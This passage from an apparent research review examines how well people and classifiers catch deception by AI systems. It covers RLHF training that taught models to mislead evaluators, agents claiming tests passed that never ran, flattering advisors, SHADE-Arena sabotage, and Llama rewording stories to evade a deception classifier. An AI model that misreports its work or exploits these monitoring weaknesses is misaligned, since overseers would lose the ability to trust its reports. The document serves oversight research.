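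O'Donnell and Chan (2025) knew of no earlier replication of this protective effect. They tested it in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, a Registered Report, which means reviewers had approved the design in advance. The first experiment repeated the original design, with four subtle false details and, for some participants, a fifth that was blatant. The second used a video, and some participants took a memory test before reading the false account. Both experiments had high statistical power, so they had a good chance of detecting a real effect.

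Neither experiment reproduced either of Loftus's findings. The blatant falsehood didn't protect people against the subtle ones, and people weren't immune to the blatant falsehood itself. O'Donnell and Chan also analysed their data in many different ways, and most of these analyses showed no significant benefit from the blatant falsehood.

In her reply, *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* (2025), Loftus takes the replication to suggest that even blatant misinformation can influence people and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence from an experiment in which a doctored Disney advertisement led 16% of participants to remember shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland. This can't have happened, because Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros. character, but he is a close substitute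 for Mickey Mouse, much as Moses is for Noah.

A falsehood is blatant only to someone who knows the fact it contradicts. The experimenters chose a detail they expected witnesses to remember, but a witness who hadn't noticed it would find nothing odd in the false version. A monitor who is certain that a project has no tests is better able to spot a falsehood about them, so the failed replication doesn't show that such a monitor would accept a report of 40 passing tests.

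The evidence for the protective effect is now weak. O'Donnell and Chan's results agree with Houts's experiment, in which early big lies did not make students detectably less likely to repeat a later small one. The evidence for explicit warnings is stronger. Loftus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings given after the misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half on average, although some studies found no benefit. They also cite research in which warnings about specific details worked much better than general ones. Someone who finds an absurd claim in an agent's report would therefore help the next reader more by listing the other claims that need checking than by calling the agent unreliable.

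### From trivia questions to agents' reports

Participants in these experiments were not evaluating a source that might be deceiving them. The researchers planted errors in trivia questions or in accounts of a theft, and no speaker stood to gain from them. A monitor who suspects that an agent has learned to exaggerate its success has more reason to read carefully than a student answering trivia. But half of the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were faulty, and participants were told that such questions might appear. A monitor who finds a false statement in only one report in fifty has less encouragement to keep looking.

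The illusion also requires the reader to know the right answer, and a monitor who hasn't opened the log doesn't know it. The comparison with the Moses question works best when the monitor already knows the conflicting fact, for instance because it was in the original request. Suppose a monitor asked for end-to-end tests, which operate a whole program as a user would, and the agent reports that all the integration tests passed. Integration tests check only that parts of the program work together. Many programmers who know the difference might still miss the substitution, though few would accept a report that the spelling checks had passed.

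These experiments are weaker evidence that people overlook wrong numbers, because most of them replaced names and other words. The number 40 is close to 38, but a reader who remembers the exact figure has only one feature to compare, and it doesn't match.

Missing an error can also damage what the reader knows. Beucler and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen faulty questions did worse on later open questions about the same facts. A monitor who overlooks the error in "integration tests" today may therefore be a little less likely to object to it next week. Monitors who kept the original request beside the report and ticked off each item would not have to compare the two from memory.

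## How well do people catch false statements made by AI systems?

In the Moses experiments, nobody stood to gain from the errors. In more recent experiments, people judge statements from language models, some of which were told to lie or have learned to win approval. People tend to do poorly unless they already know, or can look up, something that contradicts the false statement.

### Picking the liar out of two

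Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a detective game called *RogueAI* and ran it for three days at an Italian science festival. The player reads a short case, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account, and questions two AI suspects up to four times each. Both suspects run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and have instructions to persuade the player not to shut them off. One must tell the truth, while the other may lie but doesn't have to, so no single trick question is sure to expose it. At the end, the player shuts off the suspect they think is the liar.

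Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 61%), which is somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The result looks slightly better than the 54% from research on human lies, but the task is also easier. The player can compare two suspects, and truth bias can't help the liar because the player has to accuse one of them. For a choice between two options, signal detection theory gives

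d′ = √2 × z(share correct) = 1.41 × 0.166 ≈ 0.24

which is also the average that Bond and DePaulo found for human lies. The exact match is a coincidence, since a player judges several answers at once and a typical judge in the older studies heard one statement. Still, the game gives no sign that AI liars are easier to catch than human ones.

Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of players asked both suspects similar questions, which made no significant difference either. Players were right in 50.6% of the games where they accused a suspect directly, compared with 60.2% of the others. A gap this large would arise by luck about 6% of the time if accusations made no difference, so it may not be real. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already made up their minds, and that an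 accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. Struggling players may also have been more likely to accuse a suspect.

The players' main difficulty was that they had nothing to check the suspects' answers against. They could ask about timestamps and access logs, but only the suspects could answer, and players who asked about these did no better than those who didn't. The liar's style differed measurably from the truthful suspect's, but players seem to have made little use of the difference.

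The liar chose its own lies, so the game can't show whether small lies are harder to catch than large ones. But in one scenario, the liar had to pretend throughout to be a different character, which is a large departure from the truth. Players caught it 46.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% and 55.4% in the other two scenarios. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a large lie is easy to catch when the listener can't check it.

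### Three sets of deceptive behaviour, three very different scores

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online participants without special expertise questions from nine existing datasets, three of them about deception. Three to five people answered each question. The table compares the accuracy of their majority answers, of individuals, and of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the same questions.

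| Dataset | Questions | Majority | Individuals | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |

SHADE-Arena tests whether anyone notices when an AI agent commits sabotage during routine work. Different researchers built the three datasets for different purposes, so the datasets differ in their material and questions as well as in how subtle the deception is. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that people catch obvious deception and miss the subtle kind.

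The share of deceptive items alone could also produce such a spread. The reluctant monitor in the first section flags 30% of deceptive reports and 10% of honest ones. It is right 78% of the time if one report in five is deceptive, but only 42% of the time if four in five are, even though the lies are no more subtle. Ruling this out would require separate hit rates and false-alarm rates.

The scores are also less precise than they look. On SHADE-Arena, 42.2% means 27 of 64 questions. If each question had two possible answers, people guessing at random would score this low or lower about one time in eight.

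Xu and colleagues also read the cases where people and the AI disagreed. On SHADE-Arena, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in operations that looked routine. This is consistent with people mainly noticing what conflicts with their expectations. But the pattern comes from interpreting examples, and the researchers did not set out to compare plausible and implausible sabotage.

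They also tried two ways of using AI to help people, on the 191 questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about across the datasets. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

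In the second method, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed on those it was unsure about. This helped with long reading passages and web searches but not with deception. Given a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Only about 30 of the 191 questions came from the deception datasets, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, a checklist given to monitors may have the same gap if it covers the work but not whether the report is honest.

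### An advisor that is always wrong

A monitor who works with the same agent for weeks might learn when to doubt it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well people learn this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant.

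The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Last question | Feedback | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant had been unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant had been unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant had been confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
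| Participant had been confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, participants were 95% confident on average in their correct answer to the last question before they talked to an advisor. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched answers by chance. Without feedback, 48% switched after talking to an advisor that had been wrong in every conversation. For the advisor with a perfect record, 38% switched. The difference was not significant, so participants seem to have learned nothing useful from the advisors' records.

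This happened even though the instructions warned that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and asked participants to think critically. Trust started high and fell only when people saw that the advisor had been wrong. A monitor who accepts reports without opening the logs gets no such feedback, so they are in the same position as the participants in the second and fourth rows.

In Experiment 2, people rated the consistently wrong advisor as wrong more often than the consistently right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally readily. Even participants who received feedback rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely reasons for an advisor's wrong advice, although the advisor was following instructions to mislead them.

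In the fourth experiment, some advisors were other participants and some were GPT-5. In the last conversation, people accepted 63% of the model's false claims but 33% of the false claims made by a person. Of those who talked to the model, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a person does not explain the difference. Human advisors knew less about the subjects and wrote messages about a quarter as long, which may explain much of it. People may distrust AI in general, as some of the surveys described earlier suggest, and still find a particular argument from an AI persuasive.

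### Knowledge helps, but only when it is firm

Jones and colleagues also combined the four experiments to see whether true claims persuade people more than false ones. They used only conversations in which the truth of the advisor's claim did not depend on its record. Their statistical model gives these predictions for how often people would switch to the AI advisor's answer:

| Participant's confidence in their own answer | Advisor's answer true | Advisor's answer false |
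|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

If we treat refusing to switch as flagging the claim, d′ is only about 0.04 at 50% confidence and 0.49 at 90%. Unsure participants accepted true and false claims almost equally often. Those who were confident and right were less likely to switch, but most of them still did.

This partly supports the earlier account of prior plausibility. People resist a false claim more when it conflicts with something they firmly believe, and low-grade deception rarely does. For example, a monitor is unlikely to have a firm belief about whether two particular tests ran this morning.

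However, plausibility alone does not fully explain the advantage of true claims. If it did, the advantage would also appear when the advisor states an answer without arguing for it. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only such a hint. In the first four rounds, among those who received no feedback, 25% accepted true hints that contradicted their answer and 32% accepted false ones. The advantage appeared only in conversation, perhaps because a true answer is easier to explain. The advisor used more mathematics and general principles when it argued for a true answer than when it argued for a false one.

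The choice of questions probably matters too. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and participants answered only about half of them correctly. On such questions, a plausible answer is no more likely to be true than an implausible one, so people's expectations can't help them much.

Some false answers were hard even for the advisor to defend. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9. When instructed to argue for day 5, the advisor gave up in 54% of conversations, either admitting that the participant was right or correcting a participant who had agreed with it. On 11 of the 30 questions, it never gave up. A falsehood that contradicts simple arithmetic is therefore risky because the listener may know better and a few questions can make it hard for the speaker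 to defend, whereas a report that 40 tests passed when 38 did carries neither risk.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that nobody had told to mislead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People can't rate every answer, so a program that imitates the raters usually gives the reward. Wen and colleagues suspected that this training might teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing.

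Researchers tested two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote short programs. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often the readers and students approved wrong answers and programs.

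| Task | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

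Training removed the errors that people could easily see. Before training, the first model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or offered evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence included believable statistics. The second model's faulty programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests but failed more thorough ones, and their code was harder to read.

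An answer to a two-choice reading question is either right or wrong, so the false answers did not get any closer to the truth. The trained model made them look more like correct ones, and people approved them more often. Smaller falsehoods therefore can't explain the increase in approvals on that task. Greater plausibility could explain it, but so could better arguments, because the evaluators had to judge the whole argument.

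The experiment is also dated. Its models had about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. Companies now train on many other signals, including automatic checks that an answer is correct. The result shows that training on approval can favour errors that people overlook, but not how often this happens in current models.

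### Doctors and programmers reviewing AI drafts

Professionals reviewing work in their own field should have firmer knowledge than students answering puzzles. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues of 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies and could edit the drafts before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

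On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts. For each draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, and only one physician dealt with the errors in all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The physicians were answering patients rather than looking for errors, so the results probably describe ordinary use better than a lie-detection experiment would. But the summary doesn't report how often physicians flagged correct drafts as wrong, so it is unknown how well they could tell erroneous drafts from correct ones.

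*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, argues instead that omissions should be harder to catch than false statements, because the text contains nothing wrong to notice. With four faulty drafts and 20 physicians, Biro's study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

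Wrong advice can also mislead experts who have the evidence on screen. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

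Experienced and less experienced radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so their difference in skill became obvious only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the experienced radiologists resisted the bad advice more than twice as often, but they were still wrong more often than right. Their advantage fits the finding that firm knowledge protects people from being misled.

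People may react this way to bad advice whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had.

Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking such notes usually know what they said, and a misheard word often makes little sense in its sentence. Like blatant lies, such errors conflict with what the reader knows.

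*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a similar result from a smaller audit of 50 AI drafts. The model had invented one treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed it, all except the least experienced. Six drafts also left something out, but when the same physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time. They may not have thought the omitted details were important, in which case the gaps would hardly have looked like errors to them. A single invented treatment is not enough to establish a detection rate.

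Evidence about programmers is thinner, and a limited search found no study that plants bugs in AI-written code and measures how many professional programmers catch. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 26.7% said they used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Those who reported reading more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53). These answers are self-reported, so programmers who say they read carefully may simply have a better opinion of their own work. The survey also can't count bugs that nobody has found yet.

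### When the AI agrees with the reader

Most of these experiments measure what happens when an AI contradicts people. A false statement should be harder to catch when it agrees with what the reader already believes. The AI may also gain a better reputation than it deserves.

Suppose a monitor is right about 80% of two-choice questions and judges advisors by how often they agree with the monitor's own view. One advisor simply repeats whatever the monitor believes. The other answers independently and is right 95% of the time. The independent advisor agrees with the monitor when both are right or both are wrong:

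(0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.77

This advisor seems wrong to the monitor 23% of the time. The advisor that repeats the monitor's beliefs never seems wrong to the monitor, but it is actually wrong four times as often as this advisor is.

People do seem to use agreement in this way when nobody tells them the right answers. Jones and colleagues discuss an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people could tell good human advisors from bad ones without feedback by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. This works only if people's own answers are mostly right. Jones and colleagues made their participants wrong about half of the questions they discussed, so agreement was no longer a useful sign. This may be why the participants failed to learn which advisors were reliable.

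Flattery may help an AI in a similar way. Among AI advisors that disagreed with the participant, those that used flattery in their first message were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 2.49), even after Jones and colleagues adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it disagreed. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so the AI may have flattered participants more when they already seemed open to persuasion. The newer model in their fourth experiment also flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor.

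### Why field reports can't settle the question

Companies and researchers publish many accounts of AI systems misleading people in everyday use. If blatant lies made up most of these accounts, that might mean that they are common, or only that people notice them. The number of known cases is

known cases = cases that occurred × share that someone caught

and only the left side is visible. The two sets of invented figures below would produce identical incident logs.

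| | Cases that occurred | Share caught | Cases in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If small overstatements are hard to catch** | | | |
| Small overstatements | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Blatant lies | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| **If small overstatements are easy to catch** | | | |
| Small overstatements | 125 | 80% | 100 |
| Blatant lies | 100 | 90% | 90 |

Greenblatt's examples of agents overselling their work have the same limitation, since he could describe only cases he eventually discovered. Collecting more such accounts would not help, because they would also leave out the cases nobody discovered.

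Organisations rarely check everything an AI system writes, although doing so would solve the problem. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI system to help write 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. An error in any of the other notes would be recorded only if someone happened to notice and report it.

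Even a full check depends on how strict the checkers are. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI note-taking products, using two AI models to review possible errors. Changing only a reviewer's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. Reviewers are likely to disagree most about small errors, because few would dispute that a note is wrong when it records an operation that never took place.

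The reference answers can be wrong as well. Fox and colleagues used AI auditors to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Anyone who scored an AI's notes against these would miss any omission the clinician had also made.

Automatic tools can examine far more material than people can, but they find only certain kinds of error. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) checked about 302,600 changes made by AI coding assistants, using software that inspects code without running it. Of the problems these changes introduced, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The software can recognise a risky pattern in the code, but it can't detect when an agent falsely claims to have run a test.

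### The missing experiment

Researchers can avoid undercounting errors by planting them, because they then know how many there are. To compare low-grade deception with blatant lies, they must also vary the size of a falsehood and its prior plausibility separately. A limited search found no experiment that does this with people judging AI systems.

The closest results don't separate the effect of a falsehood's plausibility from the effect of its distance from the truth. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues caught major fabrications more often than minor ones, but a major fabrication is likely to be less plausible too. Houts's small and big lies have the same problem.

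A suitable experiment would give every participant the same report from an AI coding agent, "All 40 tests ran and passed." To make the report plausible, half would first read that the tests had passed every night for a month. To make it implausible, the other half would read that last night's run had failed because of a broken server. Participants could open a log listing 40 results, 38 results or none, which makes six groups. Researchers would use the two groups whose logs list 40 results to measure how often people flag an honest report. They could then calculate d′, a measure of how well people tell false reports from honest ones, separately for plausible and implausible reports.

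The design would also separate suspicion from detection. Because the report is identical in all six groups, the number of missing tests can't affect whether someone opens the log. It can matter only afterwards. If people never flag a false report without looking at the log, then

hit rate = share who open the log × share of those who notice the problem

Suppose 20% of people open the log when they expect success and 70% when they expect trouble. Of those who open it, suppose 60% notice that two results are missing and 95% notice that all of them are. These invented figures give the following hit rates:

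| | Expecting success | Expecting trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests did not run | 12% | 42% |
| No tests ran | 19% | 67% |

A study with only the top left and bottom right cells would find 12% and 67%, but couldn't separate the effect of size from that of expectations. All four cells together show that expectations mattered much more than size in this example. Real results might show the opposite, particularly if most people opened the log regardless of what they expected.

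The results would apply better to oversight if some participants had to approve or reject the report while others used it to plan the next step, because people tend to believe a statement unless something prompts them to doubt it (the truth-default). Each person should also see only one false report among several honest ones, since repeated false reports would put them on guard. With only one false report per person, researchers would need about 330 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 25% of one group and 35% of the other caught the false report.

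Planting errors on that scale is feasible. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course whose AI assistant sometimes gave students code with small, realistic bugs, along with feedback. The paper analyses 2,636 sessions. A similar system could add false reports about testing, although students would know less than working programmers about what a normal test run looks like.

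## Which cues to human lying carry over to AI systems?

The players who questioned RogueAI's two suspects had no logs, so they could only look for cues in the answers. Psychologists have proposed reasons why each common cue should work in people, which help predict whether an AI system would show it. If fear raises a liar's voice, for example, that cue won't appear in a written report. The size of the lie matters too, because someone inventing a whole afternoon has more to make up than an agent that reports 38 tests as 40.

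Many of the standard estimates of cue strength come from the 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues. The table shows some of the cues that *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists as having been studied at least ten times. A cue's strength, d, is the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller on that cue, in standard deviations. It is like d′, but describes a cue instead of a judge. The last column gives the accuracy of someone who used that cue perfectly, assuming equal numbers of lies and truths, and normal distributions with the same spread for liars and truth-tellers.

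| Cue | Studies | d | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Silent pauses | 15 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Higher vocal pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Giving fewer details | 24 | 0.30 | 56% |

### Nervousness and body language

Fear and guilt can affect the body, so many theories predict that liars will show signs of nervousness. But the estimated differences between liars and truth-tellers have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. In a 1981 meta-analysis, the effect size (d) was 2.26 for vocal pitch and 1.49 for pupil dilation, which would make either one an excellent lie detector. By 2003, the figures were 0.21 and 0.39. Gaze, smiling and posture showed no useful difference in any of the meta-analyses that Levine compares.

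An AI's written report doesn't include cues such as vocal pitch and pupil size. RogueAI could read its suspects' answers aloud, but it gave each suspect a fixed synthetic voice that didn't depend on which one was lying. Overseers lose little without these cues, since they barely help detect lies in people.

### Amount of detail

Liars tend to give less detail than people telling the truth. They have to invent the sights, places and times that someone who lived through an event can recall, and they may avoid doing so because someone could check. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis that puts the difference at 0.55 standard deviations, but its own estimates range from 0.28 to 0.45. Even at 0.55, someone who used this cue perfectly would be right only 61% of the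 time.

It is also hard to say how much detail an honest account should contain, because some people talk more than others and some events offer more to describe. Vrij and colleagues therefore looked for features that are easier to spot:

- Truth-tellers mention more complications, such as missing a friend who was waiting at another entrance (d between 0.51 and 0.62).
- Liars give more details that anyone could guess, such as that guests at an Oscars-themed party dressed up (0.40 to 0.46).
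- Liars offer more excuses for having little to say, such as that a bungee jump took only moments (0.37 to 0.50).

Vrij and his collaborators had introduced these cues themselves. Every study in the analysis used interviews, so the results may not apply to written reports.

Detail can help reveal lies, but few people know how. In *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 35% of the 246 people surveyed thought liars give less detail and 37% thought they give more. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were no better at spotting lies.

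Judging only how detailed a statement is seems to detect lies better than judging its truthfulness, according to *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had 338 people read alibis from students who had either walked around campus or staged the theft of an exam. Some readers rated how truthful each alibi was, using any cue they liked, and their ratings of honest and deceptive alibis barely differed. Others rated only how detailed each alibi was. When the researchers averaged the detail ratings and applied a cut-off, they classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50% to 52% using the truthfulness ratings.

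Considering more cues made people less accurate. In two later experiments, people who judged detail alone were right 58.9% and 66.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% and 59.1% for those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In another experiment, interviewers scored 44 people for detail on the spot and believed anyone who scored at least six out of ten. They were right 79% of the time, but the experiment had no comparison group.

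The material in these experiments suited the method. In one set of transcripts, honest accounts contained an average of 38 details and deceptive ones 26, a much larger difference than usual (d = 0.96). The liars had also been told to lie, and they described recent events that an honest person could easily recall. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible.

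Even if a test never ran, a language model can produce file names, timings and error messages for it as fluently as if it had. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the trained models supported wrong answers with believable invented statistics. Unless someone checks the details, they are therefore weak evidence that an AI system is telling the truth.

Detail is an even weaker cue when the misstatement is small. An agent that ran 38 of 40 tests but claims to have run them all has real details about nearly all of its work, so its report could be almost as detailed as an honest one. A human liar can do the same by changing one fact in a true story.

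Excuses may carry over better as a cue, at least after someone has found a problem. Greenblatt's agents, for example, cited invented time constraints. But an agent whose small overstatement has gone unnoticed has no reason to offer an excuse.

### Hesitation and signs of mental effort

Pauses and slow answers reveal almost nothing about whether a person is lying, and sounding uncertain is only a weak cue, even though lying should take more thought than telling the truth because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and hide what really happened. Interviewers can try to make lying harder, for instance by asking unexpected questions. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such methods reached 60% accuracy, or 55% after a correction for publication bias.

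Delay is an even poorer sign of lying in an AI system than in a person. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whether or not the statement is true. A model that writes out its reasoning first may take longer to construct a lie or to work out a difficult honest answer. Busy servers also cause delays.

Hedging is different because it appears in the text. Candussio and colleagues compared 2,269 answers that RogueAI's two suspects gave in Italian:

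| Feature | Truthful suspect | Deceptive suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions asked back, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |

The deceptive suspect hedged more and asked the player three times as many questions, which may have been a way to avoid answering. A simple classifier using hedging, questions and ellipses identified the liar in 75.6% of games, compared with 56.6% for the players. Questions mattered most, followed by hedging. Even just choosing the suspect who used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

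The classifier compared two suspects in the same game, so a monitor with a single report should expect lower accuracy. By the formula used earlier for the players, the classifier's d′ is about 0.98, which would allow at most about 69% accuracy in judging one suspect alone. Hedging by itself is a much weaker cue. An answer with a hedge is about 1.8 times (0.298/0.166) as likely to come from the deceptive suspect as from the other suspect. If 2% of an agent's reports were deceptive and the same ratio applied, finding a hedge would raise the probability of deception only to about 3.5%.

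### Why an overselling agent may leave no such signature

The deceptive suspect in RogueAI had a crime to conceal and told a different story from the truthful one, so the differences in their wording could come from the act of deceiving, from the stories themselves, or from how GPT-4.1 plays a suspicious character. The figures also cover everything the deceptive suspect said, not just its lies.

An agent that oversells its work may have no secret role to hide. If it falsely writes "All 40 tests ran and passed" out of habit, nobody has asked it a question, and it has no reason to dodge one. It may write the same sentence when all 40 tests have passed.

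Hedging might even be a sign of honesty in an AI agent. An honest agent that skipped two tests might write, "38 tests passed, but I could not run two others, so there may still be problems with payments." An agent overselling its work would leave out the uncertainty. A monitor who had learned from RogueAI to distrust hedges would suspect the honest agent.

The classifier also learned from games in which the researchers knew who was lying. A company could train one on its own agents in the same way, but it would first have to check many of their reports in full. It would probably have to repeat the work for new models, and any overstatements the checkers missed would enter the training data as honest reports.

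### Do any cues in wording hold up from one setting to another?

Cues to lying often work well in one study and fail in the next. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, found that combinations of cues predicted lies with nearly 70% accuracy, but Levine argues that such results are often overfitted. A researcher who tests ten cues on 100 interviews will probably find some that separate the liars from the truth-tellers in those interviews. A formula based on those cues is likely to do much worse on new interviews.

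Levine describes a 2005 experiment that showed this problem especially clearly. The researchers trained some people to look for four cues that earlier research had supported, and others to look for four that it had not. The group trained on the supposedly valid cues did worst, even worse than people with no training. When the researchers analysed the recordings, they found that three of those four cues were reversed, so that a cue expected more often in lies appeared more often in truths, or vice versa. The recordings showed only two speakers, who differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths.

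A monitor who works with one AI model might avoid some of this variation by learning how that model usually writes. But to learn which cues indicate that the model is being deceptive, the monitor would still need examples known to be deceptive.

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested whether writing contains reliable cues to deception. They asked people to argue for a given statement in German or English, and treated an argument as deceptive if it contradicted what the writer said they believed. Common linguistic cues, such as hedging and the use of "I", had negligible correlations with deception. In comparable English datasets from other researchers, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but the cues differed between datasets.

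Automated models performed well on some of the older text collections but near chance on the new ones. Large language models tended to call most texts honest, even at larger sizes. When the researchers asked them to reason step by step, the models called too many texts deceptive instead. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier success may have come from quirks in how researchers collected the texts.

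These texts were arguments, not accounts of what the writers had done. Sincere and insincere arguments for a statement can use the same public facts, so they have little chance to differ in remembered detail. The results therefore don't rule out cues in reports about events. The case for such cues is stronger than this study alone suggests, since a recent meta-analysis of 3,653 machine-learning models found an average accuracy of 74.4% across different kinds of deceptive text. But good average accuracy on familiar kinds of text doesn't show that a detector will work on an AI agent's reports.

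When a language model rewrites a text, it can also remove the cues a detector relies on. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that separated truthful from deceptive personal stories with 78% accuracy. They then asked people and Llama 3.3, an older language model from Meta, to reword stories so that the classifier's label flipped but the meaning stayed the same. Each could make up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label after each one.

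| Task | Success rate of people | Success rate of Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a deceptive story read as truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truthful story read as deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed several cues in the directions that theories of lying predict. For example, they added words about thinking when they wanted a true story to seem deceptive and removed them when they wanted a deceptive one to seem true. Llama removed such words in both cases. The classifier rated stories as more truthful after Llama rewrote them, almost regardless of the goal.

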